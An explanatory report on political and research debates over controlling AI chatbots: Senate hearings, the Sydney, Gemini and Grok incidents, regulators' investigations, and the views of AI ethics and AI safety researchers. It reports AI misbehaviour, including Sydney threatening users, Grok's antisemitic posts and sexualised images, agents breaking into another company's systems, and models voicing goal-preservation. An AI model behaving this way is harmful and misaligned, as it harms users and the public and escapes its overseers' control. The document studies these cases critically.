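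Russell said that developers don't know what objectives large language models have, and repeated his worry that the models absorb human goals. He used Sydney to illustrate this worry on the World Economic Forum's podcast, but not in his spoken testimony. He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning that we should expect machines to take control once they surpass us. He also asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

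In arguing for recalls, he put spending on start-ups working on artificial general intelligence at about $10 billion a month, far more than any government agency could spend on making AI safe. If the government could order a company to withdraw a system until the company proved that a forbidden behaviour would never happen again, the company might go out of business. That risk would give it a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

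Amodei was more worried about the near future. He thought that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. He wanted developers to have to pass safety tests before releasing a model, but he warned that the science of testing was at an early stage. He said it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviour before releasing it to many users. Microsoft's chief technology officer had said something similar about Roose's conversation. Amodei expected that at least once a system would pass its tests and still turn out to be unsafe, so the government would need a way to recall it.

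Two real cases entered the discussion of control: Auto-GPT and LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Blumenthal raised Auto-GPT again, and Amodei replied that such programs were not very effective yet but gave "a taste of the future". Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta after the first version of LLaMA leaked. Amodei explained that a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or cut off a user who misuses it, but can do neither once other people have their own copies.

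LLaMA is therefore a better example of an AI that is hard to correct than any of the chatbot incidents. Microsoft could shorten every conversation with Sydney at once because nobody else had a copy of the model, but Meta could not change the copies of LLaMA that had leaked. The leak involved no memorable conversation, which may be one reason it never became as famous as the chatbot incidents.

Blumenthal also asked about incidents in general. The Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of aircraft accidents and failures, but AI companies had no duty to report anything, even failures that astonished their own engineers. All three witnesses supported such a duty. A reporting duty would have helped only if companies recognised incidents. Microsoft's forum staff had not understood Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney, so they probably would not have known to report it.

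Hawley worried instead about who would control AI. His idea of a dystopia was one, two or three corporations controlling AI and acting as governments unto themselves. He spent much of his time asking Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would not ease this worry and could make it worse.

### What did Hawley ask Microsoft?

By the third hearing, on 12 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law. They proposed licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, and liability for companies whose products violate privacy or civil rights or endanger the public. *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing, opens with two very different views of control from industry.

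William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". He argued that AI is a program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it can produce, so people will always decide how much power to give it. Sydney did have those limits, but they are not enough to support his conclusion, because people can give a system more power than they realise, or find that it uses its power in a way they did not want.

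Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed that the worst threats were still science fiction, but wanted a law to help keep them that way. He asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water supply or a city's self-driving cars, and compared them to the circuit breaker in a house. His proposal was about correction, and it would not have applied to Sydney, because a search engine does not control critical infrastructure.

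Later in the hearing, Hawley confronted Smith with Roose's conversation while questioning him about children's use of Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft allowed from the age of 13. He wanted a higher minimum age. Bennet had used Sydney in the same way six months earlier. Both senators cited a conversation in which an adult journalist had pushed a chatbot to its limits, and asked what the chatbot might say to a teenager.

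The comparison has some merit, since Roose knew how language models work and was still unsettled, and a 13-year-old might well be more so. But Microsoft had restricted the chatbot since that February conversation. To judge the risk in September, the senators needed to know how the restricted version behaved with children.

### Why did the debate turn to product liability?

In 2025 lawmakers had a real example of what a chatbot might do to a teenager. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had been talking with its chatbots for months. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of her case to proceed.

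Judge Conway's reasoning mattered to the question of whether AI can be controlled because it separated the app's design from the ideas in the conversations. She let product-liability claims about defects in the app proceed, and she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. This early trial-court ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it had caused the boy's death.

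In April 2025 Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Character.AI and two other makers of companion chatbots to ask how they protected young users. In August, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta after Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The complaint against Meta was about what its own rules permitted, whereas Microsoft had not wanted its Sydney chatbot to declare its love. Better control over a chatbot's output would not fix a rule like Meta's, since it would only make the chatbot follow the rule more reliably.

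On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing at which Garcia testified. So did Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Two bills followed within six weeks:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn.
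- The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to check users' ages and make chatbots disclose that they are not human.

The deaths gave Hawley much stronger evidence for a remedy he already favoured. In May 2023 he had proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue, and the AI LEAD Act is close to that proposal. That summer, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from being sued over what their users post.

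Liability gives a company a reason to improve output control, because the company pays for failures it could have prevented. It is less suited to loss of control, because a court can order compensation only after the harm, and a company can't compensate people for a disaster that costs more than it owns. At the July hearing, Russell used the analogy of a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. He thought the company should be liable if a customer built a bomb, but most people would also want someone to stop the sale.

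Checking users' ages would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because the incident did not involve a teenager confiding in a chatbot. The proposals that fit it best are from 2023, such as tests before release and Russell's kill switch for systems that break into other computers. At the time, senators had only forecasts to support them. The break-in is much better evidence for those measures than Sydney was, because it involved the behaviour that Russell wanted the switch for.

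### Did an incident change any senator's mind?

Congress mostly used the chatbot incidents to argue for protecting children and consumers, although the letters about Gemini's images and Grok also raised the question of who sets a chatbot's views. One reason is that Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, whose work includes suing companies on behalf of consumers. Another is that chatbots that might harm teenagers fitted a subject on which senators already agreed and had bills. Durbin told the May 2023 hearing that the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online the week before. Many of the senators who spoke that day compared AI with social media, which some, including Blumenthal and Booker, blamed Congress for failing to regulate.

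Some senators had chosen their remedies before Sydney became widely known in February 2023. Blumenthal said he had called for abolishing Section 230 about 15 years earlier. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator in 2022, as a House member. Sydney probably gave these senators, at most, another argument for something they already wanted.

The hearings are a small sample, and a senator could have found Roose's column frightening without mentioning it in public. But when Hawley explained in May 2023 why the subject had become urgent, he said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal said ChatGPT and similar tools had fascinated the public for months. Both senators were describing the arrival of a new technology, and neither mentioned a chatbot that had gone wrong.

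## How did Gemini and Grok raise the question of who controls AI?

Hardly anyone suspected that Microsoft wanted Sydney to insult its users, but critics accused the people in charge of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok of pushing the chatbots towards their own opinions. Someone who suspects a company of doing this may believe that it has too much control over its chatbot.

### Why did Gemini draw Black Nazi soldiers?

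Google gave Gemini the ability to draw people in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks users had seen it produce Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many were angry because it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation the next day. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. It had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, which would explain the soldiers. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive, which would explain the refusals.

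Raghavan, a senior vice president, did not describe how the tuning worked. Google could have retrained the image model or used software to add words to users' requests before the model received them. Outsiders could not verify the company's explanation of what it had been trying to do, though it fits the pictures well.

Many critics saw it as political. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported that some of them, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". Musk, whose company makes a rival chatbot, also accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to IANS (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Gemini had often downplayed or ignored white people.

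The critics had a point, because Google did have a preference about who should appear in Gemini's pictures and had deliberately built it into the product. But the most embarrassing pictures, such as those of racially diverse German soldiers under Hitler, came from applying that preference where nobody at Google wanted it.

Some Republicans in Congress suspected that the Biden administration had influenced how AI companies moderated content. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, later wrote to 16 companies, including Google's parent Alphabet but not xAI, according to Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. He asked for their communications with the administration about moderating content, to find out whether officials had coerced them or colluded with them in censorship.

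Jordan's request covered AI in general and could have uncovered pressure from officials. It was less suited to explaining Gemini's pictures, because Raghavan's account could be true without it. Google's staff could have chosen the tuning to please customers or because they thought it was right, and correspondence with the government would not necessarily show which.

### Who edited Grok's instructions in May 2025?

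Grok's unprompted posts about "white genocide" in South Africa began early on 14 May 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt Grok uses on X, but that the company did not disclose what had happened to the people responsible. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and "core values".

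xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without a review. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Nor had the company explained by then whether the May edit was behind a reply in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust.

Of all the chatbot incidents, this one comes closest to a person directly steering what a chatbot says. Somebody edited a few instructions, and Grok repeated the message across X. It is less clear that the owner did the steering. If xAI told the truth, an employee changed the prompt against the company's wishes, and xAI's mistake was to let that person do so unchecked. Two such edits in about three months suggest that either xAI was managed carelessly or its explanation was a convenient excuse, and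 only its records could show which.

### Why did Grok praise Hitler?

The July 2025 posts came days after Musk boasted of an improved Grok and xAI published new instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. PolitiFact reports that the instructions also told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased.

On 8 July Grok named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". It called itself MechaHitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were repeatedly involved in extreme left-wing activism. It also wrote rape fantasies about an X user and gave advice on breaking into his home.

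xAI did not blame the instructions it had just published. It said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Engineers then ran ablations, experiments in which they remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions they identified as the cause:

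- to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI said these instructions made Grok go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. According to The Blaze, Grok's account also disclosed an instruction to be "maximally based". "Based" is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without apologising for them.

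The explanation is plausible, and it resembles Microsoft's claim that Sydney tended to reflect its users' tone. But Musk's own explanations kept changing. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The next day he blamed a fault in the system prompt. Wendling (2025) reported in *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* that on 12 July Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the underlying language model.

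In August xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress almost the opposite in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the posts had not come from the underlying model, and that nobody had altered its parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

Lim and Musk could both be right. The model may not have changed that week, as Lim said, and it may already have contained plenty of ugly material from the internet, as Musk said. The old instructions would then have made that material more likely to appear. But Lim's letter gives the impression that xAI solved the problem by deleting a few lines and adding tests, whereas Musk thought the company needed a better model.

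Neither explains what part, if any, the published instructions played. Both those instructions and the old ones encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect. xAI had pushed Grok in this direction on purpose and then, by its own account, again by accident. The posts, their timing and the published prompt are public, but xAI is the only source for the ablations and the history of the old code.

Grok gave users another explanation, that "Elon's recent tweaks" had dialled down its "woke filters". Members of Congress quoted this explanation to Musk, but it is poor evidence, because a language model has no special access to information about what its engineers did. Grok can repeat its instructions or posts on X, where Musk had just been boasting about the update.

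### Did xAI lose control of its image tool?

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia state lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the last week of the year. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

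X at first stressed its users' responsibility. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then limited the tools on Grok's X account to paying subscribers and announced that it would block such images in places where they are illegal, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Reuters later found that Grok was still making such images, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

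xAI did not blame an old piece of code or a rogue employee this time. Its successor, SpaceX Super Intelligence, said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened protections. Virginia's lawsuit replies that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". It accuses the company of removing standard protections and advertising a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.

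The lawsuit also cites Grok's published instructions. HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, a longer copy of the same story, reports that these told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply a child. No court has yet decided what the company intended by the instructions.

Virginia argues that most major AI developers had designed their products so that they could not produce sexualised images. If Virginia is right, the owner chose how permissive to be, the choice had little to do with anyone's political views, and the episode is poor evidence that developers cannot prevent such pictures. Vergnolle cites a report that the team responsible for preventing serious harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025, at a company with tens of millions of users. A company with so few people on safety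 has hardly tested how much control is possible.

### What did lawmakers ask about Grok?

Members of Congress wrote to Musk about the Hitler posts within days. The following week, the Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and some of the same members then wrote to the Pentagon.

| Date | Who signed | Recipient | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | 19 Democrats and 1 Republican in the House | Elon Musk | What did xAI change, why, and what did it expect to happen? |
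| 18 July 2025 | 10 Democrats in the House | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Can Musk alter the government's version of Grok on his own? |
| 22 July 2025 | 14 Democrats and 2 Republicans from both chambers | Elon Musk | How does xAI test Grok before an update? |
| September 2025 | Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat | Department of Defense | Who is accountable if Grok fails? |
| 2026 | 6 Democratic senators | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | What safeguards apply to Grok in defence networks? |

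The first letter, printed in full in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025) from Josh Gottheimer's office, rests on two different theories of Grok's behavior. The lawmakers ask Musk for the motive behind his "improvements" and their intended outcome, which assumes that somebody chose to move Grok in this direction. They also ask why a reasonable observer should not conclude that Nazi ideology is embedded in the model's training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. On that theory, nobody had to choose that direction, and removing some filters was enough to expose what the model had learned.

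In their letter of 22 July, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), the lawmakers asked mainly about testing. They wanted to know whether xAI had followed its usual process before the May and July updates, and whether anyone had seen signs of antisemitism beforehand. They also asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". The answers would help to establish whether xAI had missed the fault or accepted it.

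The ten House Democrats who wrote to Hegseth were more direct about Musk, warning of relying on a product "subject to the whims of an unaccountable CEO", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*. They asked whether he could change Grok's answers or see classified information. They also doubted that Grok's behaviour would remain stable in military use. Those fears call for different remedies, because restricting who may edit the prompt would protect the Pentagon from Musk but not from a model that behaves unpredictably without any edits.

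Field reported in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* that Warren wanted to know how xAI's contract differed from those of other AI companies. The senators who wrote in 2026, led by Jon Ossoff, also cited Grok's sexualised images as a reason for concern.

Republicans signed the letters to Musk about antisemitism, but none signed those to the Pentagon. Don Bacon, the only Republican to sign the first letter, co-chairs a House task force against antisemitism. He told the Nebraska Examiner that hate speech may be constitutionally protected, but that private companies can and should restrict it. A letter to Hegseth also criticised the Trump administration, which gave Democrats another reason to sign and Republicans a reason not to. Each party has more readily suspected an owner of steering a chatbot when it disliked that owner or the government buying the product.

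The letters drew at least one substantial reply, from Lim. Tom Suozzi, one of the Democrats who had led the House letter, called it thorough. The Pentagon did not give up Grok despite the letters, and Ossoff's group was still objecting to its use in 2026.

### What have regulators done?

The main official investigations into Grok concern the sexualised images. Countries such as Britain have laws against sharing intimate pictures without consent, whereas a chatbot's political slant is usually legal. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January 2026, but most of the larger cases have moved slowly.

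Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had stopped Grok's account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the case open. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some pornography on X was accessible without an age check, but X had fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom had still not issued even a provisional finding about Grok.

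The European Commission ordered X in January to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). That case was undecided in early December. The Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including its misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

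In these cases, who controls Grok is partly a question of company boundaries. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* notes that Britain's rules were designed for material users post, and do not clearly cover pictures the platform's own software makes. European law requires very large platforms to report on the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never mention Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as "low risk". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it that the reports should have covered it. Otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by describing its chatbot as a separate service.

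The Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their states' consumer protection laws. Their cases treat Grok as a badly designed product, so they can succeed without showing that Musk had a political aim. In the same period the European Union began to enforce a ban on AI tools for making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The outcry over Grok prompted the ban, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*. The ban is the firmest result so far, though Vergnolle doubts that new rules help much if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

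Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", and Jordan had made a similar accusation against the Biden administration. People who object to a company's influence over a chatbot often want a government to limit that influence, and others then object to the government's influence.

### Did the question change from "can anyone?" to "who does?"

These incidents could suggest that people first asked whether anyone could control AI and then, after Gemini and Grok, asked who was controlling it. The letters to the Pentagon fit that interpretation. So does a comment in Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* that Musk wants to skew Grok's answers to divisive questions, and that the federal government has yet to address the ethics of this.

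The incidents fit the idea of owner steering less well. Both companies could clearly change how their chatbots behaved, but neither could control the result exactly. Google wanted Gemini to show a varied group of people when asked for football players, but Gemini also depicted Nazis that way. xAI wanted Grok to be less cautious about giving offence, and Grok called itself MechaHitler. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both that and a left-wing caricature.

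The likely reason is how language models learn. An instruction to be politically incorrect makes a model more likely to produce the many kinds of text that tend to accompany that attitude in its training material, which include openly racist text from the internet as well as blunt remarks. The owner chooses the instruction but may find out how far the model has gone only when users complain. One person can therefore have too much control over a chatbot while having too little control over what it says.

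Josh Hawley was already worrying in the Senate about who controls AI in July 2023, seven months before Gemini's pictures. The older question of whether AI can be controlled at all returned in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The evidence that the wider debate changed is mostly commentary, plus the letters and a handful of headlines that named Musk. The large news studies by Ryazanov and colleagues and by Bruinsma and colleagues end in 2023, and the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues ends in October 2024, so they can't show how Grok's posts affected coverage. None of the polls discussed earlier included a question on whether people worried more about a company losing control of its chatbot or about the company's owner using it to spread his views.

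Pew's question about confidence in AI companies comes closest. The two parties' answers moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if people judge AI partly by who runs it. Musk worked for Donald Trump's administration between the two surveys, but so much else changed with the presidency that Grok's effect, if it had any, can't be isolated.

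## Why did AI ethics and AI safety researchers draw different lessons?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers had long disagreed about AI's dangers, but both groups thought Microsoft had behaved badly with Sydney. Ethics researchers mostly study the harm that existing systems do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour, while safety researchers mostly study how to keep more capable future systems under control. The term "AI safety" is itself disputed. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz complained that people worried about racist chatbots were "hijacking" it, although he called racism in AI a very real problem.

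### The case that Sydney was a company's failure

The argument that Sydney's lesson is about present harm runs roughly like this:

1. Bing's chatbot predicted text, and its threats and declarations of love imitated things people had written.
2. Microsoft chose to release it without adequate testing or safeguards.
3. The people who build and release a system are responsible for what it produces.
4. Talk of a scheming machine hides that responsibility and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

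It follows that governments should make companies answer for the products they sell now.

This version combines several people's views. The part about Microsoft comes from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. In a comment to the Associated Press that *AI #1* reproduces, he said OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT, so it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. He also thought Microsoft was being disingenuous in treating the failures as just a matter of tone.

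The part about scheming machines comes from a statement that DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published on 31 March in response to the pause letter. Gebru wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender and the rest of the team behind "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They wrote that describing AI in human terms deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. In their view, people then trust the text too much and blame the wrong party, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

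The statement lists three harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It doesn't mention Sydney. It calls for input from, among others, immigrants facing "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

Many of these harms happen when a system does what its owner wants. Better output control would not help an immigrant whom a border system tracks accurately, and it might make things worse. A chatbot that insults users against its maker's wishes is therefore a fairly minor example for this group. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, was blunter about priorities in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

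### The case that Sydney was a warning

On 15 February 2023, a day before Roose's column appeared, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of Sydney's threats in a post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He published it on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. He was most surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have fine-tuned the model, since many of its failures were either new or worse than ChatGPT's.

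Hubinger, Mowshowitz and others who read Sydney as a warning relied on something like these premises:

1. Microsoft did not want its chatbot to threaten users and had good reason to prevent it.
2. It released a chatbot that did so, and could not fully explain why.
3. Companies will build more capable systems by similar methods and in a similar hurry.
4. If a capable system can act in the world, a gap between what its developers want and what it does could cause a disaster that they cannot undo.

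On this view, Sydney could be harmless and still be a bad sign. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, answered "yes and no" to the question of whether Sydney's behavior was the first sign of the risks he had been writing about. He thought the chatbot was probably acting out a story it had seen before, that the fault might be easy to fix, and that it posed no risk of global catastrophe. But he was disturbed that companies were racing to build bigger systems while knowing very little about how they worked inside.

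Mowshowitz hoped that Sydney might serve as a fire alarm, because it was frightening enough to get people's attention while anyone could still shut it down. But he also feared that it would lead companies to adopt precautions that only hid later warning signs.

Hubinger raised a more specific possibility, which he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing might run on a larger model than ChatGPT and that this sort of failure might be harder to remove from larger models. He cited a paper he had worked on, in which larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources or preserve their goals. Mowshowitz pointed out that expressing such a desire is very different from acting on it. A reader noted that, according to the same paper, large models tend to flatter users, whereas Sydney picked fights with them.

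Gwern's explanation of Sydney was that Microsoft had skipped the lengthy training on human ratings that made ChatGPT polite. This weakens the scary hypothesis further. If he was right, Sydney can't show that this training fails on larger models. One commenter under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* called this good news. Another replied that users had already found ways around ChatGPT's training, so it was not a reliable safeguard.

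Gwern later added a note that his account had been confirmed. His account also undercuts Narayanan's remark, since Microsoft can't have removed guardrails it never had. But it strengthens the claim about haste, because a rich company would then have left out a known safety step to launch sooner.

### Did anyone think the chatbot meant it?

The researchers most worried about Sydney mostly agreed that its words were imitation. Karnofsky said so, and Mowshowitz had given his readers a similar warning. DAIR's complaint about imaginary minds therefore applies better to some of the news coverage than to these researchers. It partly applies to Karnofsky, who wrote of "mysterious new minds" and "digital brains", though he put the second phrase in quotation marks.

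The sharpest objection to Hubinger's word "misaligned" came from John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. He argued that a model can write that its rules matter more than not harming someone without being willing to harm anyone to protect those rules, or even having any. He would have called an output misaligned if it caused harm or if the model had optimised it to cause harm, and most of the screenshots met neither condition.

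Hubinger answered that he had meant only that the chatbot was misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, a polite assistant. That is a claim about controlling the chatbot's output, and Narayanan could have accepted it.

Others in the discussion were less sure that a model's words would remain separate from its intentions. One asked what would happen if a future model could send requests over the internet and wrote that it was thinking about ways to kill someone. Its next action would depend partly on that sentence, so a model imitating a murderer might go on to act like one. Another described existing robots in which a language model wrote a plan and a second program turned it into movements, so a violent sentence could become an instruction to the robot.

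Someone also proposed an experiment in which a user would tell the chatbot that reading a certain actor's name would make them kill themselves, then provoke it by talking about prompt injection and see whether it wrote the name. A second user tried this about five times. The chatbot's replies sounded annoyed and it usually ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. Five attempts are far too few to establish much, and its training may simply have led it to avoid the subject. Still, the experiment tested whether hostile text came with harmful conduct, which the screenshots could not show.

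### Whom would the chatbot serve?

Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, found Roose's conversation less eerie than others did. His column of 26 February 2023, which Jordan News also ran as *The imminent danger of AI is one we are not talking about*, argued that Sydney had correctly inferred that Roose wanted a strange story and had given him one, even though this embarrassed Microsoft.

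Klein expected this to end soon, because Microsoft and its rivals "hold the keys to the code" and would adjust their chatbots to serve the companies' interests. That worried him because search engines make their money from advertising, which is a business of persuasion, and companies had built language models to sound convincing. He was more frightened by a Bing that knew a great deal about him and was "coolly trying to manipulate" him for an advertiser than by a Sydney that played along with science fiction. He had similar fears about scams, political campaigns and foreign governments.

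Mitchell told Klein that language models were poorly suited to search, but that companies had put them there because they made the most money from search advertising. So the business model might explain both the premature release and the manipulation Klein feared would follow.

Klein's argument is a forecast about advertising, and the Sydney affair offers little evidence for it. He mentions a book by Tim Hwang, a former director of a Harvard and MIT initiative on AI ethics, who argues that most online advertising doesn't work. Klein worried that chatbots might make it work much better.

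The business-model argument shares DAIR's focus on companies, but it assumes they will get better at output control. People who read Sydney as a warning doubt this, at least for more capable systems. Both fears can come true for the same chatbot, as Grok's history suggests.

Mowshowitz compared advanced AI to a poisoned banana, and people who worry about who will own it to monkeys arguing over which of them gets to eat it. If nobody can make such a system safe, it hardly matters whether Musk or Google gets it first. But ownership clearly matters for a chatbot that people use today, and the quarrels over Gemini's pictures and Grok's instructions were almost entirely about that.

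Mowshowitz also imagined how people could lose control to a search engine with no goals. Suppose it gives friendlier results to people who have praised it online. People and companies start praising it to get better treatment, critics keep quiet, and eventually nobody dares to restrict it. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, but the scenario shows that a business incentive and a loss of control need not be separate dangers.

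Klein's emphasis may have shifted quickly. In late February 2023, he complained that people were stuck on what the technology could do. Two weeks later, on 12 March, he asked readers of *This Changes Everything* to consider for a few minutes the possibility that AI is more profound than electricity or fire (Klein, 2023).

### Where exactly do they disagree?

The two groups agree about much of what happened. Narayanan and Mowshowitz both thought the release was premature and the safeguards poor. One LessWrong commenter defended Microsoft, arguing that companies run limited tests to find such faults. Others replied that a search engine that lied to and insulted users was not ready even for a limited test.

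Both groups also objected to secrecy. DAIR wanted laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs. A commenter on Hubinger's post wanted Microsoft and OpenAI to share far more about how they had trained and tested the chatbot, and why they had thought it was ready. A reader later commented on the LessWrong copy of *AI #1* that it was "infuriating" that neither company had ever explained what went wrong.

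That secrecy makes the disagreement harder to settle. Karnofsky treated the lack of a clear explanation as a sign that developers don't understand what they build. But outsiders may have lacked an explanation because Microsoft kept its records private. If the company skipped a training step, its engineers may have understood the fault well enough, and Sydney is weaker evidence for his view.

The disagreement is over the third premise of the warning argument, that a failure to control a system's output today is evidence about more capable systems. People who accept this premise argue that developers will probably still train systems on huge amounts of text, understand the results poorly, and face commercial pressure to release them. Critics can reply that Sydney failed for a particular and avoidable reason. DAIR objects to the question itself, because if "powerful digital minds" are imaginary,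 Sydney can't be evidence about them.

The view that Sydney was only predicting text doesn't imply either answer. A text predictor can be dangerous if someone connects it to tools, so the warning argument doesn't depend on the machine having secret wishes. Microsoft's responsibility for the release doesn't settle the question either, because a company can be entirely to blame for a system it cannot control.

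Some people find weak failures reassuring. A commenter on Hubinger's post quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who described his small children's hopeless attempt to deceive him at hide-and-seek. Ng concluded that abilities develop slowly, so people would see deceptive AI coming well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it. The commenter thought people talk themselves out of every warning this way. Since nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, some people will always see it as a minor bug.

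That fairly describes the argument over Sydney, but evidence is still useful. Researchers could check whether unwanted behaviour becomes rarer or more common as models improve, at companies that use the best available training. They could also check whether the behaviour appears only in what the systems write or also in what they do. Sydney was one chatbot that probably lacked that training and could do little except write.

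### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Many AI ethics researchers also object that talk of catastrophe does damage even if it is sincere. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post article in which critics compared such fears to religion.

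Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the objection as a formal argument. It begins with the premise that talk of extinction has four effects:

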